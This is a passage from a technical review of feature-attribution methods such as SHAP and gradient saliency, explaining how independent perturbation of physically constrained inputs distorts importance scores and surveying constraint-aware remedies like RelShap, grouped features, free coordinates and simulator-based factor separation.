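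Pressure received the highest scores. Cremades and colleagues note that earlier work found that friction had the most influence on the velocity along the flow at this height. They attribute the difference to the network's reliance on combinations of pressure and friction, because its error grows when the correlation between them is broken. By their explanation, the scores partly measure the effect of breaking that correlation.

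To check the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring pressure points with the average and measured the error again. The error rose quickly, peaked at about 12% of the maximum velocity in their normalised measure when they had replaced about 30% of the points, and then fell. For the two friction maps, the error levelled off at about 1.5%.

Lost information can't explain why the error falls, because a map with 60% of its points replaced contains less information about the flow than one with 30% replaced. Even a network that made the best use of the remaining information would do no better with the 60% map. A partly altered map evidently disrupted the network's predictions more than an almost flat one, which the network could largely ignore. The size of the drop is therefore a minimum for how much of the peak error came from the alteration itself. Published applications rarely put any number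 on this effect, although this number concerns the error of the predictions and not of the SHAP scores.

Replacing 1% of the pressure points had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The predicted velocity rose far above its original values across an area much larger than the replaced points, because each point influences the predictions around it.

Cremades and colleagues conclude that engineers should give priority to accurate pressure sensors. That is reasonable for someone who will use this particular network and is worried about a faulty sensor, since a fault can produce this kind of mismatch. But it is not a basis for choosing which sensors to install, because a lack of pressure data would not affect a network trained on friction alone in the same way.

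They also report that regions with nearly average pressure have little importance. This is partly built into the method, because the average is the baseline and a point with exactly average pressure has to score zero. The baseline doesn't explain why the most extreme values also scored lower than those one to two standard deviations from the average, so that part of the result is more informative.

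### Two kinds of importance

A network can also seem not to use an input that carries a lot of information. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* trained networks to predict how much heat, moisture and momentum small weather systems over the Gulf Stream carry up or down. The full network has 244 inputs, including winds, temperatures and humidity at 22 heights.

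Many of these inputs depend on one another. Where winds converge at one height, conservation of mass requires the air to move up or down, so the vertical velocity depends on how the wind changes horizontally. Meteorologists compute another input, the energy available to rising air, from the temperature and humidity profiles. SHAP's marginal value function changes any of these inputs without adjusting the others.

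The study compared SHAP with retraining. Adding the vertical velocity to a network that already had all the other inputs improved its skill by about 20% for every flux. The terms that describe converging winds also helped considerably. Yet in the full network, SHAP assigned fairly small scores to the vertical velocity and extremely small scores to the horizontal wind changes.

The study partly explains the result for vertical velocity, which matters most in heavy, organised rain. Such rain makes up only about 0.3% of the data, so it hardly affects an average. For the converging winds, the researchers suspect that the network relies on other inputs that carry much the same information. If so, the two results are compatible, because SHAP describes only the inputs that this one trained network relies on.

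How much an input helps also depends on which other inputs the network already has. Moisture helped a lot when the researchers added it to the basic dry variables alone, but much less once the network also had the wind and temperature differences. So retraining doesn't give dependent features a fixed importance either.

### Exposure to the problem and the size of the error

These studies establish that the problem occurs in scientific practice. Researchers give their models inputs that fix or limit one another, and then explain the models with methods that change those inputs separately. Many researchers know about the problem. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) survey the use of explanation methods with surrogate models and list highly correlated inputs among the constraints that these methods often handle poorly. In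 their abstract, Vent and colleagues warn of distorted attributions.

Measuring how wrong the scores are requires a correct explanation to compare them with. The Lorenz equations supplied one, but none exists for the jet taggers or the atmospheric network. The 4.44 in the jet test is the size of the network's response. That response could be almost entirely a reaction to contradictory inputs, or the network might respond just as strongly if $k_T$ changed in a physically consistent way.

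A few cases can't show how common serious errors are either. Palar and colleagues found 8,097 publications from 2025 that mention both machine learning and "interpretable", but that count doesn't show how many of them explain models with constrained inputs or how many reached a wrong conclusion.

Explanations can differ for reasons other than impossible inputs, so a strange score isn't a reliable sign that the inputs were impossible. *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences* (Li, Wang and Barnard, 2024) uses three case studies on materials and molecules to show that equally accurate models can lead to different explanations of the same task, and that different explanation methods can produce different results for a single model.

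### From the model to nature

Scientists usually want to learn about their subject, such as particle jets or weather, rather than about the neural network they use to model it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) separate these aims in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They define interpretability as the ability to understand a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to map the model onto knowledge of the field.

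Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that explaining a model after the fact cannot establish how nature works, however good the explanation is. They cite the quark–gluon study as an example of the practice they examine. Researchers can check that a model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the model. Neither check tests whether the model reaches its predictions through the same process that operates in nature.

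For example, the cosine on the quarter circle can be written as either $x$ or $\sqrt{1-y^2}$. If a model uses the first formula, SHAP credits only $x$. Someone who concluded from this that the horizontal coordinate produces the cosine and the vertical one plays no part would be wrong about the geometry, even though the model and the explanation are both perfect.

Some philosophers hold that reliable tracking is enough to justify belief. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions, since a forecaster can trust a good weather model without knowing how it works, but they reject it for claims about mechanism. They still allow researchers to use an explanation to suggest how a phenomenon might work and then look for independent evidence. They argue that the suggestion needs some support from outside the model, such as existing theory or an experiment, even to count as a serious hypothesis.

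*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) takes a more favourable view. It defends these methods as legitimate tools for producing scientific knowledge, arguing that structured interpretation can lead to insight. The two positions are compatible if the interpretation brings in the outside evidence.

Oh and Jin assume for the sake of argument that the explanation is faithful. With constrained inputs, that assumption can fail, because a score can accurately reflect a network's response to impossible inputs but misrepresent its response to real ones. Known constraints can also rule out some physical interpretations of a score before any experiment. No natural process changes a pair's $k_T$ while its $z$ and mass stay the same, so a score for $k_T$ alone can't measure the effect of such a process.

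An input can get a high score even if changing it would have no effect on the outcome, and using only physically possible inputs doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model estimates pressure from two instruments. One reads the pressure plus an electrical drift, and the other reads only the drift. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so SHAP rightly gives the second a score, even though the drift alone reveals nothing about the pressure. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, call such an input a suppressor. A confounder can also produce a misleading score. It is a hidden cause of both an input and the outcome, like the weather system that moves a barometer and brings a storm.

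Clark and colleagues tested whether attributions reflect what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group of networks used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. The attribution scores barely reflected this difference in training, which explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark's area. Whether the test picture contained a watermark explained more than 45%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

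The networks classified photographs, and the five methods included a gradient-based version of SHAP but neither LIME nor ablation, so the percentages may not carry over to jets or turbulence. The watermark also received much less importance when the researchers stored bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. This effect probably has a counterpart in jet and turbulence data, where an attribution map may partly reflect the measurement scale rather than what matters in nature.

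The atmospheric study shows how easily researchers can find a physical explanation for a surprising score. Its SHAP scores linked upward moisture flow to cold air near the surface with warm air above it, a stable arrangement that would normally hold rising air back. The researchers suggest that the stability may suppress ordinary vertical convection and so leave room for air that rises along a slant. Vent and colleagues instead attributed their own surprising result to an error of SHAP. Either kind of explanation could be right in either study, and the scores can't be used to tell which is. The atmospheric researchers also caution that such methods reveal correlations, which don't necessarily imply causation.

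Researchers could get the outside evidence for these systems, because the jets, the turbulent flow and the Gulf Stream weather all came from simulations. For example, they could cool the air near the surface in the weather simulation, let the winds and humidity adjust according to the equations, and measure whether more moisture rises.

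## Methods that build the constraints into the explanation

When some explanation methods change one of a model's inputs, they use a known constraint to determine which other inputs must change with it.

### Completing a partial input

Lee and colleagues designed RelShap for tables built from databases. It fills in absent features so that known rules hold. Most of these rules are functional dependencies, such as "age determines life stage". RelShap finds them in the database's declarations, in the query that produced the table and in the table itself. The user then decides which to apply.

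For each coalition, RelShap first adds every feature that the kept ones determine. If it keeps an age of 35, it also keeps the life stage "middle". It fills the other features from another row, as the marginal value function does. If a filled-in value breaks another rule, such as the range of ages allowed for a life stage, RelShap moves it to the nearest allowed value or draws a new one. It then calculates the scores as usual, with Kernel SHAP or another sampling method.

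An optional step traces each row back to the database records behind it. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so keeping that age also fixes the applicant's employment and total transactions. This goes further than the constraints justify, since it excludes a salaried 35-year-old only because the table has none.

The model in that example rejected the 35-year-old's application. Kernel SHAP runs the model on impossible combinations of age and life stage, and gives life stage the highest score, +0.2299. RelShap gives life stage a score of exactly zero and ranks age first. The score is zero partly because life stage adds nothing to a coalition that already contains age. But life stage must also have no net effect in the coalitions without age, which depends on the model and the data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the zero may not generalize.

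They also work through a small example where both features keep some credit. Let $x_1$ be a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely, and let $x_2$ be half of $x_1$, rounded up. For the input (8, 4), the model $x_1 + x_2$ outputs 12, which is 5 above its average.

| How the method fills in the absent feature | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the rule | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Using the rule only from $x_1$ to $x_2$ | 4.25 | 0.75 |
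| Using only possible pairs | 2.75 | 2.25 |

Lee and colleagues describe the one-way calculation as RelShap's result when it is given only the dependency. Keeping $x_1 = 8$ fixes $x_2$ at 4, which moves half of the credit for $x_2$ to $x_1$. But keeping $x_2 = 4$ still pairs it with all eight values of $x_1$, although only 7 and 8 are possible. Removing the impossible pairs moves credit back to $x_2$. The last row corresponds to RelShap's formal definition, which admits only inputs that satisfy every rule. Users therefore need to check which version their software applies.

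### Tests with a built-in trap

To compare RelShap with other methods, Lee and colleagues built a model that outputs 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for others. They then added a term that is zero for every real applicant but takes an arbitrary value when age and life stage contradict each other, with the value depending on life stage. They scaled up this term from 0 to 10 times its basic strength.

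A good explanation should rank age above life stage, because this output can't be computed without the age. Applicants aged 35 and 54 both have the life stage "middle", but only one is over 50. The quarter circle is different because either coordinate is enough to compute the cosine.

| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% | Life stage came first more often as the added term grew |
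| Conditional SHAP, estimated | 4.8% | Life stage came first for a substantial share of applicants |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% | Life stage came first for a substantial share of applicants |
| RelShap | 0% | Age always came first |

The added term acts only on impossible inputs, so it cannot affect RelShap or any other method that avoids all such inputs, including an exact version of the conditional value function. The test does show that a few impossible inputs can affect an explanation if the model responds strongly enough to them, and that estimating the conditional distribution did not remove them all. Lee and colleagues also found RelShap stable with four features and on two real datasets, using the same kind of added term.

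The evidence is less direct without the artificial term. Five of the nine datasets had no range or exclusion rules. On these, an average of 64–74% of coalitions broke at least one dependency, depending on the sampling method. RelShap often changed the rankings substantially, but there is no known correct ranking to compare them with. The datasets cover subjects such as credit, customers and speed dating, not physical systems.

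RelShap can save time because some coalitions become identical. Keeping only age now gives the same inputs as keeping age and life stage, so the model only has to run once for both. With four features and this one rule, 16 coalitions reduce to 12. On data about customers who cancel a service, this halved Kernel SHAP's time per explanation from 24 to 12 seconds. But on German credit data the time doubled, from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, because there were few duplicates to remove. Enforcing range and exclusion rules can slow it much more, and raised the time from 46 to 225 seconds on the speed-dating data. The rules only have to be found once, which took at most 12 seconds for seven datasets and about eight minutes for the speed-dating table, which has 121 features.

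### Do table rules carry over to physical laws?

These methods also work well for features computed from other features. If a dataset contains two wind components and the speed, a method can recalculate the speed from the components in every altered input. The same approach works for the energy column in the Duffing study, because the starting position and velocity determine the energy. A formula is even better than a table here because it also covers combinations missing from the data.

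Finding such rules automatically is much harder with continuous data. RelShap accepts a rule if rows that share a value in one column never differ in another. But if every temperature in a table is unique, as is common with continuous measurements, temperature appears to determine every other column, including humidity and pressure. One of the nine datasets, a table of suppliers with 22 features, yielded 426 rules, many probably accidents of this kind. Lee and colleagues warn that false rules found in small datasets carry over into the explanations.

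Rounding can hide a true law. If two rows have the same wind components, 3 and 4, but speeds of 5.0 and 5.1, the search rejects the rule that the components determine the speed. RelShap has an option for approximate rules, but it counts the groups of rows that contain different values and ignores the size of the differences. A scientist therefore has to supply a physical law as a formula with a numerical tolerance.

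Even a correct formula may not divide the credit usefully between features. On the quarter circle, RelShap would avoid the impossible inputs, but because $x$ and $y$ determine each other, it would give both the same uninformative score, as the conditional value function does.

When the inputs are shares of a whole, the rule that they sum to 1 determines a missing share only if all the others are known, and a coalition often contains too few. Suppose that a method keeps the first of a rock's three shares, 0.5, and takes the other two, 0.3 and 0.5, from another rock. The total is 1.3, so the two borrowed shares must be reduced, but the rule doesn't determine how. They could shrink in proportion, or one could absorb the whole difference. A conservation law in a fluid leaves far more choices, because many velocity fields can satisfy it and match the same few kept values. Completing the field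 then requires further assumptions about the flow, which also affect the scores.

### Changing linked features as one group

A method can avoid this completion problem by changing linked features together. For Shapley values, the group then counts as a single feature, so each coalition contains all of it or none. Ablation can replace the whole group with values from one real case.

In the quarter-circle example, keeping or replacing $x$ and $y$ together gives every altered input either the explained angle or another real angle. For the model $x + c\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$ with evenly spread angles, the group's score at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.637 = −0.037 for any $c$, because the $c$ term is zero on the circle.

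Calculating separate scores and adding them up afterwards is not a safe substitute. Suppose that a model also uses a free feature $z$ and contains the term

$$c\,z\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1)^2,$$

which is zero for every real angle. Take the input (0.6, 0.8) with $z = 1$, and the baseline (1, 0) with $z = 0$. If the method changes $x$ and $y$ separately, this term adds $0.137c$ to the score of $z$ and subtracts the same amount from the combined score of $x$ and $y$. If $x$ and $y$ form a group, the term contributes nothing to any score.

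Weather researchers have proposed grouping variables for similar reasons. In *Physical XAI* (2025), a talk at the SciPy conference, Charlie Becker of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) argued that standard explanation methods often violate physical laws when applied to Earth system models. Becker's approach changes groups of variables together, "relative to their own distributions". The NCAR researchers used it on AI weather models and on a model that predicts the type of winter precipitation, such as rain or snow. *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification* (Becker, Gagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a physically consistent model for that task.

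Changing variables together can still produce an impossible result. Suppose the temperature is 2 °C and the dew point, the temperature at which the air's moisture would start to condense, is 1 °C. If their standard deviations are 8 °C and 6 °C, lowering each by one standard deviation gives a temperature of −6 °C and a dew point of −5 °C. A dew point above the temperature means the air holds more moisture than it normally can. Copying both values from one real case avoids such impossible results, provided that no constraint links these variables to other features.

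The NCAR work also applies Sobol indices to groups. A Sobol index is the share of the output's variation that a group accounts for on its own:

$$S_g = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_g]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

The usual interpretation of these indices requires independent inputs. Grouping inputs helps if most of the dependence is within the groups. However, the indices describe the model over a whole dataset rather than a single prediction. The talk's published summary does not report how much any of these changes improved the explanations.

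Grouping reduces computation, since six groups require only 64 coalitions however many features they contain, but it doesn't divide credit within a group. Saavedra (2023) explained an NCAR precipitation model feature by feature and found that several methods ranked ground-level temperature first. If the temperatures at all heights form one group, its score can't show whether the ground or the air above mattered more. Smaller groups would show this but could create a sudden jump in temperature at their edges. A conservation law makes it harder to choose a group size, because each cell of a fluid exchanges mass with its neighbours. A group large enough to avoid breaking the law might have to include the whole flow, and its single score would just be the difference between two predictions.

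### Using free coordinates

Some constraints disappear if the explanation describes the input differently. A point on the quarter circle needs only an angle $\theta$, which can take any value from 0 to 90 degrees. The model does not need retraining. The researcher can explain the function

$$h(\theta) = f(\cos\theta, \sin\theta),$$

which computes both original inputs from the angle before it runs the model. SHAP, LIME and ablation can then change the angle without leaving the circle, and the arbitrary term with $c$ never affects the output.

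Many physical constraints allow something similar. In a two-dimensional flow of constant density, both velocity components can come from a single function $\psi$:

$$u = \frac{\partial\psi}{\partial y}, \qquad v = -\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial x}.$$

Any smooth $\psi$ gives velocities that conserve mass, so a method can smoothly change $\psi$ in one region and recompute the velocities from the formulas. If the flow has walls, $\psi$ must also stay constant along each wall so that no fluid passes through.

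The new coordinates must also be able to vary independently. For three mineral shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ that sum to 1, suitable coordinates are $a$ and $r = b/(b + c)$, the fraction of the remainder that belongs to $b$. Both can take any value between 0 and 1 (for rocks with some $b$ or $c$), and every combination is a possible rock. Using $a$ and $b$ and calculating $c = 1 - a - b$ can produce impossible rocks, since combining $a = 0.7$ from one rock with $b = 0.6$ from another gives $c = -0.3$.

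Free coordinates still don't give a unique explanation. Suppose a model outputs the third share, $c$, and we compare the rock (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with the baseline (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The output is 0.3 lower for the rock whichever coordinates we use, but the Shapley values depend on that choice.

| Coordinates | Scores |
|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | $a$: −0.30, $b$: 0 |
| $a$ and $c$ | $a$: 0, $c$: −0.30 |
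| $a$ and $r$ | $a$: −0.154, $r$: −0.146 |

All the altered inputs in this table are possible compositions. The results disagree because "changing $a$" means something different in each row. With the first pair, $b$ stays fixed and $c$ changes to compensate. With the second pair, $b$ does so instead, while $c$ stays fixed. With $a$ and $r$, the other two shares shrink or grow in proportion.

For an even starker example, take a model that outputs wind speed, and compare a wind with components (3, 4) with a baseline of (5, 0). Both winds have a speed of 5. If the features are speed and direction, each feature gets a Shapley value of zero. If the features are the two components, the mixtures (3, 0) and (5, 4) have speeds of 3 and 6.4, and the Shapley values are −1.70 for the first component and +1.70 for the second. Again, every mixture is a physically possible wind. A scientist who wants to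 know whether stronger wind or a different direction changed the output should use speed and direction, while someone studying an eastward current of air might prefer the components.

Scientists should therefore choose coordinates that describe a change that could happen and that they care about. An angle is a natural choice for a compass direction or the time of day because it is a single number, so there is no credit to divide between two coordinates. For the mineral composition of rocks, scientists may choose coordinates that match a geological process, such as one mineral dissolving while the ratios among the others stay the same.

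### Keeping only the slope along the surface

A gradient method scores features by the slope of the model's output, so it considers very small changes to the input instead of replacing whole values. If the input has to stay on a constraint surface, the part of the slope at right angles to that surface measures the response to changes that can't happen. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) removes that part and keeps the slope along the surface.

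For a known constraint, this takes one step. Let $g$ be the list of slopes and $n$ a direction of length one at right angles to the surface. The corrected slopes are

$$g_{\text{along}} = g - (g \cdot n)\,n.$$

On the quarter circle at (0.6, 0.8), $n$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the slopes of $x + c\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$ are $(1 + 1.2c,\ 1.6c)$. The formula turns them into (0.64, −0.48) for every $c$. It would do the same for LIME coefficients in a very small neighbourhood, since those are also slopes. It does not correct ordinary SHAP or ablation scores, which come from larger changes to the inputs.

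Anders and colleagues developed the correction to stop people from manipulating explanations. In their example, a bank's model adds 0.9 times a number for the applicant's gender to 0.1 times the income. The bank then adds a column for taxes, which are always 0.4 times the income, and includes the term

$$1000\,(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}).$$

The added term is zero for every applicant, so it changes no decisions. But it changes the slopes for gender, income and taxes from 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to 0.9, 400.1 and −1000, which makes gender look unimportant. After the correction, both models have slopes of about 0.9, 0.086 and 0.034, so the discrimination is visible again.

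The division of the effect between income and taxes is still partly arbitrary. Along the surface, one more unit of income raises the output by 0.1, with 0.086 attributed to income and 0.014 to the accompanying taxes. If the bank rescales taxes so that they numerically equal income, each gets 0.05. The total effect stays the same, but the separate scores change because which direction is at right angles to the surface depends on the units of the features.

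When no formula describes the surface, Anders and colleagues estimate it from the data in one of two ways. The first fits a flat surface to the nearest training examples. The second trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs and reconstructs them, and uses the directions in which its output can vary. They tested both on image classifiers that they had altered so that every explanation showed the number 42, which changed accuracy by about 0.2%. After the correction, explanations of the original and altered classifiers looked very similar. For one set of colour photographs, the autoencoder took about 48 hours to train on four graphics processors. Someone who knows about the correction can try to manipulate the corrected explanations too, but such attempts were much less successful.

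In genomics, the surface that the inputs lie on is known exactly, because the four inputs for each position in a DNA sequence add up to one. Majdandzic and colleagues therefore subtract the average of the four slopes from each slope. For example, slopes of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 become 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The correction takes one line of code and almost no computing time.

The researchers tested the correction on artificial sequences in which they had placed known patterns, using four network designs and 50 trained copies of each. It consistently brought the explanations closer to the known patterns, with larger gains at positions where the slope had pointed further off the surface. Explanations of networks trained on laboratory data also tended to look cleaner, although the researchers judged most of these results by eye. They rarely saw the correction make an explanation look worse. It changed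 some very little, and it can't remove noise that has other causes.

They also corrected Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. Most points on the path from that baseline to the sequence lie off the surface, because their four inputs add up to less than one. The correction removes part of each slope but still relies on slopes at impossible inputs. Points between two real letters aren't real sequences either, even if their inputs add up to one, so replacing one letter with another is a more direct test of what a mutation does.

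Moving the path onto the constraint surface does not solve the problem by itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, prove that, under a set of conditions, only one rule can divide the change in output along a fixed path $\gamma$ among the features:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

Suppose the path follows the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), so that every point on it is possible. For the model $x + c\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$, the rule gives $x$ a score of $-0.4 - 0.64c$ and $y$ a score of $0.64c$. Ablation gives the same scores with its impossible mixtures. The scores still depend on $c$ because the slope for $x$ alone measures a change that would leave the circle, even when the path stays on it. The corrected slopes along the same path give $x$ a score of −0.14 and $y$ a score of −0.26 for every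 $c$. The path that Zhang and colleagues use in practice comes from a model that gradually turns random noise into data, so its intermediate points need not satisfy any constraint.

Some gradient methods for physical data leave the constraints out. A common practice is to average slopes over many noisy copies of an input. In weather forecasts, this can shift high scores to the wrong places on the map, and *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) proposes a better way to combine the slopes. But the new method still creates the copies by adding random noise, which the paper calls "physically uninformed".

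### Running the simulator for every coalition

Scientists who have a simulator can skip the learned model and attribute the simulator's results to its inputs. Climate researchers have done this since 1993 under the name "factor separation". They switch influences such as carbon dioxide or ice sheets on and off in a climate model and divide the resulting change among those influences.

Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, showed that two established versions of this approach both compute Shapley values. One version switches the factors on in every possible order and averages each factor's contribution. The other first calculates a separate effect for every combination of factors,

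$$\hat v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),$$

and then divides each effect equally among the factors in the combination. Climate scientists had shown that the two versions agree for up to four factors and conjectured that they always do.

Jansma's proof uses a standard argument from game theory. The joint effect of a combination $S$ appears only when its last member joins. In a random order, each of the $|S|$ members is equally likely to be last, so each gets a share of $1/|S|$ on average. For example, in the model $4x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the first term contributes 4 to $x_1$ alone, and the joint term's 2 is split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, giving Shapley values of 5 and 1.

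The result lets climate scientists use sampling methods developed for Shapley values. For each sampled order, they start with all factors off and switch them on one at a time, giving one contribution per factor. All orders share the first and last runs, so $M$ orders of $n$ factors need at most $2 + M(n - 1)$ different runs instead of $2^n$. The scores add up to the full change even after a single order, although individual scores may still be far from the exact Shapley values.

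Jansma tested this with FaIR, a simplified climate model fast enough to run every combination of the experiment's 14 factors. The output was the amount by which warming exceeded 2 °C, summed over the years from 1750 to 2100 in a high-emissions scenario. With all factors on, the total was 141 degree-years. Carbon dioxide accounted for 127 and methane for 17, while some other factors had negative scores. Switching on each factor alone and adding the results gave 109 degree-years, so interactions made up 23% of the total.

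| Sampling | Different runs | Typical largest error, in degree-years |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 16,384 | 0 |
| 25 random orders | 292 | 4.8 |
| 50 orders in opposite pairs | 546 | 0.5 |

An opposite pair is an order and its reverse. A factor that comes early in one comes late in the other, so an unusually small contribution often balances an unusually large one. Doubling the number of random orders would alone reduce the error only to about 3.4, so most of the improvement came from the pairing. That improvement isn't guaranteed for every model. With 25 random orders, the results were good enough to identify carbon dioxide as the main cause, but an error of 4.8 is large for the smaller factors.

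Switching whole forcings, the outside influences that drive the climate, can keep every run physically valid. When a greenhouse gas is absent in this experiment, its concentration stays at its actual 1750 value. The simulator then calculates the temperature from the chosen forcings, so no one has to mix temperatures from different climates. The carbon dioxide level of 1750 never occurred alongside today's volcanic eruptions, but the combination is physically possible.

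However, some of the 14 factors are not fully separate, such as methane and the water vapour that forms high in the atmosphere when methane breaks down. Some runs hold methane at its 1750 level but keep the extra water vapour that the missing methane would have produced. FaIR can run this combination because it takes the two as separate inputs. Switching them together would remove the contradiction but give only a single score for both. A valid run therefore requires both a simulator that follows its own equations and factors that can change independently in nature.

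The method explains the simulator but does not show whether a neural network has learned the same relationships. It also inherits any errors in the simulator. A full climate model takes far longer per run than FaIR, so even 292 runs may be too many. Full models also produce random weather, which adds noise to the scores. Jansma points out that noise with an average of zero does not bias the scores, but averaging it out requires more runs.

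### Which method suits which constraint

| Constraint | Suitable method | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One category determines another, as age determines life stage | RelShap | False rules; credit depends on how it treats the reverse direction |
| A feature computed from others, such as wind speed | Recalculate it in every altered input | The computed feature gets no separate score |
| Sine and cosine of one angle | Use the angle as a single feature | None, if no other constraint involves the angle |
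| Shares of a whole | Free coordinates that can vary independently | Scores depend on the coordinates |
| One letter at each DNA position | Replace one letter with another; for gradient methods, subtract the average slope | A single replacement can't show how letters work together |
| Conservation of mass in a flow | Slopes along the surface, or a function such as $\psi$ | Slopes cover only small changes; $\psi$ may be hard to interpret |
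| Fixed values at a boundary | Keep them fixed in every altered input | The boundary values get no scores |
| States that a system reaches only after settling | Change the forcings and run the simulator until it settles | Many long runs, and no information about a learned model |

Real models often need several of these methods at once. For a weather model, a researcher might represent the hour as an angle, recalculate the wind speed from its components, and treat the temperatures at all heights as a group. For the network that recognises top-quark jets, a researcher could change the particles' momenta and recalculate all four features of every pair, so that the network never receives contradictory descriptions of the same jet. But this would give scores for the particles, and no longer the separate importance of $\ln k_T$, which the original test tried to measure.
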